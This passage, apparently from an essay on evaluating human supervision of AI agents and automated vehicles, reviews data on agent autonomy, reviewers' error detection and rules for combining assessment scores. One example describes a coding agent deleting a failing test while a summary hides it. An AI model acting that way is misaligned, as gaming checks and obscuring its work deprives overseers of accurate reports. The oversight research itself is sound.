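The same study reports that, among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct. They could also have become less watchful, but neither figure measures watchfulness.

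### Longer tasks and less frequent checks

Agents now do more between human messages. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) compared sessions by the company's engineers from February and August 2025. The average longest run of consecutive actions in a session rose from about 10 to 21, and the average number of human messages fell from about 6 to 4. The autonomy study found a similar change in the longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

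People were also less involved in more complex tasks. Anthropic examined agents that customers had built on its models and estimated that 87 percent of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent in highly complex ones. Another AI model made these estimates from the records, without access to everything the customers' staff did. Lower involvement in complex tasks is still plausible, because nobody can approve every step of a task that has thousands of steps.

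None of this measures workload directly, and supervising several agents at once may have a considerable effect. Someone who runs five agents that each ask 20 questions an hour has at most 36 seconds per question on average. This time pressure can weaken both her knowledge of the situation and her power to act in time. To find out how quickly operators' sensitivity drops as agents are added, a study would have to assign the number of agents at random, since people who choose to run five are probably more skilled or more careless than average.

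### Whether people catch an agent's errors

Controlled experiments provide better evidence of ability, but there are few of them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied people who checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. Participants found the usual record of the agent's steps cumbersome. With a redesigned display, they found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Surveys of users' confidence would therefore have overstated how much the display improved their supervision.

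In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju had 248 people use an agent for everyday tasks. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out, and people could take part in either stage. Their involvement helped when the plan was good, but they easily trusted wrong plans that looked plausible. Asking a user to approve a plan is therefore a weak safeguard unless the user can check it independently.

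Experts may be more demanding. In July 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, published a randomised experiment in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. They accepted less than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they read every line. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown may no longer hold. The gap between belief and result is more likely to last, and it suggests that evaluators shouldn't ask operators, even experts, to judge how well their own supervision is going.

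This 44 percent and the 93 percent for permission requests measure different decisions, so the gap doesn't show that METR's programmers were stricter. They were judging whether code was good enough to keep, while Claude Code's users were deciding whether an action was safe to try. Someone might allow an agent to edit a file and then throw the result away.

Experience with agents doesn't necessarily build the skill needed to check them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a test afterwards, and those who worked by hand averaged 67 percent. The largest difference was in debugging, which is close to what a supervisor has to do when an agent's code fails. Some participants who asked the assistant to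 explain its answers still learned well. The experiment covered a single short task with a chat assistant, so it doesn't show what happens to an experienced programmer after a year with agents.

A company could combine usage records with experiments by planting known mistakes in an agent's work, counting each reviewer's hits and false alarms, and repeating the test after six months of ordinary use. If a reviewer's approval rate has risen but her sensitivity hasn't changed, she has probably learned to trust the agent more. If her sensitivity has fallen, she may need practice working without the agent.

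Before blaming a reviewer for missing a mistake, a company should check what she could see. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence she needed to judge the work. For example, a short summary of code changes might not mention that the agent deleted a failing test. The company could have all its reviewers check the same work, containing planted mistakes, and give half of them the full record and half the usual summary. If the reviewers with the full record catch many more of the mistakes, the company should fix the summary before it retrains anyone.

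## How the cases combine scores and reasons

The methods for judging supervision compare like this:

| Case | What is scored | Who scores it | Scale | Rule | Where reasons or explanations enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | Answers about the situation | Computer or expert | Right or wrong | Share correct for each element | Operators' goals shape the questions |
| Reactor licence | Mistakes in a simulator | Examiner, then reviewer | 0 to 3 | Total within a competency, floor for each one | Written evidence for each mark |
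| Delft cascade | Control, involvement, understanding, responsibility | Evaluator | 0 to 5 | Lowest of the best scores | The evaluator's judgement |
| Euro NCAP | Engagement, assistance, backup | Test laboratory | Up to 100 points each | Lower of two areas, plus the third | Hardly at all |
| Tesla interviews | Drivers' accounts | Researchers | Categories | None, only counts | Coded criteria |
| Overtaking a cyclist | How well a manoeuvre suits three people | Formula | 0 to 1 | Weighted total, with a floor as an alarm | Weighted terms |
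| Simulator study | Steering, ratings, comments | Instruments, drivers, coders | Physical units, 1 to 10, categories | None, only statistical links | Comments beside measurements |
| People who check AI | Errors caught and false alarms | Evaluator who knows the errors | Rates and d′ | None in use, though Sterz requires all four conditions | Possible interviews about intentions |

The last column includes both reasons in the sense of the tracking condition, such as a pedestrian's wish for a car to stop, and justifications for a mark, such as an examiner's note about a wrong switch.

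The reactor test, the cascade and Euro NCAP each produce a verdict or a grade that depends little on people's own words. The interviews and the simulator study record those words in detail without producing a verdict. An evaluator who wants both has to choose a rule for the scores and then decide how to treat the words.

### The same scores under three rules

The Delft group's published scores of 5, 4, 2 and 2 average 3.25, and so do two very different profiles:

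| Scores | Average | Floor of 3 for each aspect | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 2, 2 | 3.25 | Fail | 2 |
| 4, 3, 3, 3 | 3.25 | Pass | 3 |
| 5, 5, 3, 0 | 3.25 | Fail | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | Fail | 2 |

The average does not distinguish an even profile from one with a complete failure. The floor identifies the even profile but does not distinguish a 2 from a 0. The lowest score does separate those two, but it is the same for the first and last profiles, even though the first is much stronger on two aspects.

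Adding scores into a total is right when more of one aspect makes up for the harm done by less of another. Yocarini (2019), in *Testing in Higher Education*, writes that introductory psychology courses may be interchangeable enough for a good grade in one to make up for a poor grade in another. She advises against allowing this in a specialised master's programme, because each course covers something the graduate will need.

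Part of a driver's reaction works like the introductory courses. If she notices a hazard a second sooner, she can take a second longer to turn the wheel and still miss it, so it makes sense to add the two times. But if she never notices the hazard, being able to turn the wheel quickly doesn't help her. When every aspect is necessary in this way, the evaluator needs to set a floor or use the lowest score. An evaluator can also combine the two kinds of rule, as in the reactor test.

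A floor suits a decision such as whether to issue a licence. Using the lowest score is more useful for finding what to improve, because it also shows how bad the weakest aspect is. Multiplying the scores, as Calvert and Mecacci did with knowledge and capacity, is a compromise, because a single 0 still gives 0 but otherwise a high score partly makes up for a low one. The first profile in the table multiplies to 80, and the second, which is more even, multiplies to 108.

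### What the numbers have to mean

Averaging grades assumes that the steps between them are equal, but the people who award the grades may not see them that way. *Is the assumption of equal distances between global assessment categories* reports a survey of 120 examiners in clinical examinations for medical students. The medical school calculated its pass marks as if the examiners' overall grades were equally spaced, but the examiners did not perceive the spacing as equal. When the researchers used the spacing that examiners reported, the pass mark rose at all 94 stations (the examination's separate tasks), and more students failed individual stations.

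The effect on final results was small because the overall pass mark rose by about 1 percentage point and few students had scores close to it. The faulty assumption would matter more at a school that also requires students to pass a certain number of stations. A licensing authority that sets a minimum score for each competency should therefore worry more about spacing than one that uses only a total score.

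The weakest aspect stays the weakest if an evaluator changes the size of the steps between scores in the same way for every aspect. But the lowest-score rule does require scores to be comparable across aspects, so a 2 for understanding has to be worse than a 3 for responsibility. If an evaluator marks understanding more harshly than everything else, it will usually be the critical aspect, whatever the operator is like.

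Converting everything to percentages, as Verhagen and colleagues did in the firefighting experiment, does not make the aspects comparable. An operator might answer half the questions about the fire correctly and rate her own responsibility at the middle of the scale. Both results become 50 percent, but they may not be equally bad. Written descriptions of each grade would help. For example, a 2 on any aspect could mean that the operator would probably mishandle a common failure, and a 3 that she would handle common failures but not rare ones.

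Setting a minimum for each aspect is less demanding, because each aspect can keep its own scale. An employer could require a reviewer of AI decisions to catch 80 percent of planted errors and to object within 30 seconds without deciding how many seconds are worth a percentage point, but would still have to defend both minimums.

### What strict rules cost

Suppose a competent operator is tested on four aspects and has a 95 percent chance of passing each, independently of the others. Her chance of passing all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent, so nearly one in five competent operators would fail. If she took the whole test twice, she would have only about a 70 percent chance of getting the same overall result both times.

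Independence is close to the worst case. If an operator's failures tend to occur together, perhaps because she slept badly, her chance of passing everything is between 81 and 95 percent. With independent tests, the authority would have to raise her chance of passing on each aspect to 98.7 percent to bring her overall chance back to 95 percent.

A lowest score also tends to be too low, as it probably was in the firefighting experiment. Suppose an operator's true level is 3 on all four aspects, and each score contains random error with a standard deviation of half a point. Over many assessments, her mean score will average 3, but her lowest score will average about 2.5, one standard deviation below her true level. With eight aspects, the shortfall would be about 1.4 standard deviations.

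The Delft cascade partly offsets this because it first takes the best score among several people, which is likely to be one raised by luck. With four aspects and three people who are equally good at everything, the two errors nearly cancel. With a larger group, the result would tend to be too high, so a cascade score of 3 means something slightly different for a team of ten than for a team of two.

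The rule for combining scores can greatly change how many people pass. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* describes 13 surgical trainees who performed simulated operations at eight stations. Nine passed on their total score, and nine passed when they also had to pass at least half the stations. Only one passed all eight, so a rule that required this would have failed at least six of the seven senior trainees. The group was small, and two of the stations may have been too hard, since fewer than a third of trainees passed them. Still, an authority that sets a minimum score for every part without checking the combined effect should expect results like this.

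Kroc and Olvera Astivia (2021), in *The Importance of Thinking Multivariately When Setting Subscale Cutoff Scores*, analyse why this happens. People whose scores are close to a cutoff are the most likely to be misclassified, and each added cutoff puts more people in that position. In one example, the cutoff is one standard deviation below the mean, and anyone within 0.2 standard deviations of it counts as unreliably classified. About 9 percent of people fall in that range with one subscale, and 16 percent with two unrelated ones. The same calculation gives 23 percent for four. If two subscales are highly correlated (0.85), the figure is only 10 percent, because they largely measure the same thing.

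Kroc and Olvera Astivia recommend setting the cutoffs jointly. An authority can test a proposed set of cutoffs with a method from Douglas and Mislevy's *Estimating Classification Accuracy for Complex Decision Rules Based on Multiple Scores* (2010). The method simulates people with known true abilities, adds measurement error to produce test scores, and counts how often the cutoffs lead to the wrong verdict.

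### Error rates in simulated examinations

Yocarini followed this approach for the first year of a Dutch university course, basing the simulated students on real results in psychology. She compared 15 rules under 144 sets of conditions, varying the reliability of the tests, how closely they were related, whether there were 8 or 12 of them, and how many the students could resit. Grades ran from 1 to 10. These are her average results for four rules that require a 6:

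| Rule | Qualified students who failed | Unqualified students who passed | Share of passing students who were qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 6 | 3% | 55% | 87% |
| The same, with no grade below 4 | 12% | 41% | 89% |
| The same, with no grade below 5 | 25% | 29% | 80% |
| At least 6 on every test | 37% | 14% | 55% |

As the floor rises, a smaller share of unqualified students pass, but more of the qualified ones fail. Yet the last column shows that passes are least trustworthy under the strictest rule, because "qualified" means something different in each row. In the last row, it means having a true score of at least 6 on every test. Few students manage that, so even a small share of the many others makes up nearly half of those who pass.

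Neither averaging the grades nor requiring a pass on every test always makes fewer mistakes overall. With a required grade of 6, averaging misclassified 14 percent of all students and requiring a pass on every test misclassified 17 percent. With a required grade of 6.5, the figures were 23 and 10 percent, probably because few students were good enough to reach 6.5 on everything, so most of the failures were correct. These percentages come from simulated courses and would be different for reactor operators.

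The error rates also leave out the main argument for a floor. A student with a high true average and no grasp of one subject counts as correctly passed in the first row, because each rule is judged by its own standard. A licensing test is meant to stop such a person if that subject is how to shut down a reactor. According to *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals*, healthcare educators often believe strongly that students should pass every paper, although a combined score tends to be more reliable. The educators can still be right, because reliability only means that repeating the test would probably give the same result.

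Even when every aspect is necessary, some leniency near the floor makes sense. Yocarini cites a 1962 proof by Frederic Lord that a separate cutoff for each test is not the best rule when scores contain error, even if a person must meet every standard. Suppose the pass mark is 60 on two tests, and the scores have a random error of 5 points. One candidate gets 61 and 61, and another gets 59 and 90. If the examiner knows nothing else about them, the chance that a candidate's true level is above 60 on both tests is about 34 percent for the first and 42 percent for the second. Yet the floor rule passes the first and fails the second. The 90 removes any doubt about one of the two requirements, but it doesn't make up for a lack of skill on the other test.

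Resits reduce the number of competent people who fail, but they also help incompetent people pass. A candidate with a 20 percent chance of passing a test has a 49 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, found a similar effect when they applied Douglas and Mislevy's method to 147 medical students in Heidelberg. The students had to pass two written examinations and a practical one, and could repeat each twice. The researchers estimated that only about half of the students who fell short of the minimum requirements would fail in the end. The estimate assumes that students learn nothing between attempts, which is too pessimistic for most of them.

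For supervisors of dangerous machines, a wrongful pass usually does more harm than a wrongful failure, which a candidate can correct a few weeks later. This favours requiring a minimum score on each aspect. An authority can protect competent candidates by testing each aspect for longer and retesting those who narrowly fail with new scenarios. It should then judge all of a candidate's attempts together, because counting only the best one rewards luck.

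### Agreement between raters

Examiners and researchers add error of their own, as the inconsistent first coding of comments in the simulator study showed.

Agreement can also look better than it is when nearly everyone passes. Suppose two examiners each judge 100 operators. They both pass 90 and both fail 2, and each of them fails 4 whom the other passes. They agree on 92 operators, but on only 2 of the 10 whom at least one of them failed, and Cohen's kappa is only 0.29. In Heidelberg, each of the three examinations had a reliability above 0.75, which Möltner and colleagues consider good. Yet the kappa between the combined verdict and the students' estimated true standing was only 0.49, partly because very few students failed. Möltner and colleagues argue that any single index loses important information and that evaluators should look at the whole table of agreements and disagreements,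 which for the two examiners above would show that they rarely agree on who is unfit.

How much a disagreement between evaluators matters depends on the rule for combining scores. Suppose one evaluator scores a system 5, 4, 2 and 2, and a second scores it 5, 4, 2 and 1. The average drops from 3.25 to 3, while the lowest score is halved. If the second evaluator had taken the point off the first aspect instead, the average would have dropped by the same amount and the lowest score would not have changed. Anyone who uses the lowest score should therefore check agreement especially on the weak aspects. In the cascade these are likely to be understanding and responsibility, which are also harder to observe than who is steering.

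A simple precaution is to have three people score each aspect separately before they discuss it, and take the middle score. The middle score makes sense on an ordinal scale, and one unusually harsh or generous rater can't move it far. The reviewer of a reactor examination provides a different safeguard, because he does not score the candidate independently.

High agreement doesn't show that the raters are right. Two examiners may both give a driver full marks for awareness because she kept her eyes on the road, but the Volvo experiment showed that such a driver can still hit the object in front of her. An organisation can also raise agreement by training its raters on easy examples, without making them better at difficult ones. Planted errors and known failures are a better check because they give the evaluator a correct answer to compare with the ratings.

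### Reporting the profile with the score

A critical score should appear beside all the scores it is based on, because profiles with the same lowest score can call for different remedies. With scores of 5, 4, 2 and 2, the manufacturer might need to explain the system better and settle who is accountable for it. With scores of 2, 2, 2 and 2, it should probably take the system off the road.

The lowest score can also hide progress. If training raises understanding from 2 to 4 while responsibility stays at 2, a manager who sees only the lowest score may think the training failed and cancel it. An average would show the improvement, but it would also rise if the company slightly improved the strongest aspect and left the dangerous ones unchanged.

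The profile lets readers apply a different rule if they disagree with the evaluator's choice. For example, a regulator that requires at least 3 for understanding can't tell from a critical score of 2 whether understanding was the problem. The profile should also include the spread of the ratings. If a score of 2 for understanding comes from ratings of 1, 2 and 4, someone needs to look again, whereas three ratings of 2 suggest an obvious weakness.

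### Four ways to join reasons to numbers

A profile still contains only numbers. Suppose an assisted car is overtaking a cyclist when a van appears in the oncoming lane. The driver steers back after three seconds, which is uncomfortably late. She says afterwards, "I wanted to give the cyclist plenty of room, and I thought the car had seen the van." Her comment contains both a reason for how she wanted the car to behave and a mistaken belief about what it had seen.

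An examiner could treat the comment as evidence for a rating, lowering the operator's score for understanding from 4 to 2 and quoting her words in his report, much as reactor examiners justify their marks. This keeps a record of the circumstances and lets a reviewer check whether the comment supports the score. But another examiner might have lowered the score only to 3, and once it goes into a table with hundreds of others, few people will go back to read the comment.

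In a study like the Tesla interviews, a researcher would code the comment under a criterion such as "misjudged what the car had detected". She could then compare drivers and notice patterns that no single comment reveals. If 30 of 100 drivers who answered the same question misjudged what the car had detected, the display probably needs changing. However, coding records only what the researcher decided to look for. The driver's wish to give the cyclist room is lost unless it has a code too, and a passing remark counts as much as a firm conviction.

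An engineer could turn the same wish into a weighted term, with a score that falls as the car gets closer to the cyclist and a weight that balances that score against lost time. Of the four methods, only this one puts the trade-off in a form that a car can use. The engineer must also state how much delay a given amount of room is worth. The formula leaves out her mistaken belief about the van, why she wanted to leave room, and whether she was right to. Calvert notes that people's reasons have to be explicitly defined and validated for each system, so a formula that suits this road may not suit a city street or a hospital robot.

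The simulator study kept explanations beside the measurements. In this example, the evaluator would report a reaction time of three seconds and print the driver's comment next to it. No information is lost by converting the comment into a score, and each piece of evidence can expose a weakness in the other. The time shows that the driver was late, and the comment suggests that a display of what the car had detected might have helped. However, the two together don't provide an overall judgment, and reading the comments of 500 drivers takes a long time.

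Santoni de Sio and colleagues accept both qualitative and quantitative methods. They say a descriptive approach is easier to construct and indicates how a system performs, while a mathematical one lets engineers fine-tune it. They add that notions such as responsibility are not meant to be quantified and will always keep a qualitative element. That is a good argument against relying on weighted terms alone, but it doesn't rule out scores for responsibility, as long as the evaluator keeps the evidence for them.

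The choice depends largely on how the result will be used. Written evidence suits a licensing decision that a candidate may contest, and codes suit a survey of many drivers. A car that has to choose a manoeuvre needs weights or something like them. Explanations are most useful to a designer who knows that something went wrong and wants to know what to change.

### When reasons and measurements conflict

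If the driver insists that she was ready to intervene throughout but took three seconds to do so, averaging her own rating with her reaction time would produce a number that describes neither. As with the simulator drivers, what she did should determine her score for acting in time, and her account can help explain the delay. The evaluator should decide before the test which question each kind of evidence can be used to answer.

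Sometimes an explanation shows that the measurement was faulty. A driver might say that she saw the van at once but that the wheel resisted her for two seconds, and the steering record might confirm it. The evaluator should then correct the measure and rescore everyone who took the test. Changing only her score would favour candidates who complain. If nothing in the record supports her explanation, the evaluator should keep the score and print her objection beside it.

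In Santoni de Sio and colleagues' preliminary results, drivers' intentions also did not necessarily match their behaviour, and the researchers ask why an automated system should satisfy the tracking condition if human drivers don't. One answer is that a company can choose how its cars behave before it sells thousands of them. It still has to know which reasons to use, though. A driver may say she wants to leave cyclists 1.5 metres but usually leave them 0.8. A car that copied her driving would ignore what she says she wants, while she might soon switch off one that followed her words. The evaluator could show her recordings of both and ask which she would defend to the cyclist.

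Different people's reasons can also conflict, and the designer again has to choose between a total and a floor. A weighted total is reasonable for a driver's hurry and a cyclist's mild discomfort, because a small gain for one person may make up for a small loss to the other. It is a poor rule for collision risk, since no amount of saved time should make up for a likely crash. A designer could first exclude every manoeuvre that passes too close to the cyclist or oncoming traffic and then use weights to choose among the rest.

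Someone has to decide which reasons set such limits. Santoni de Sio and colleagues regard the choice of relevant people and reasons as a matter for society that cannot and should not be standardised once and for all. An evaluation should therefore record who made the choice, when they made it and whose reasons they left out.
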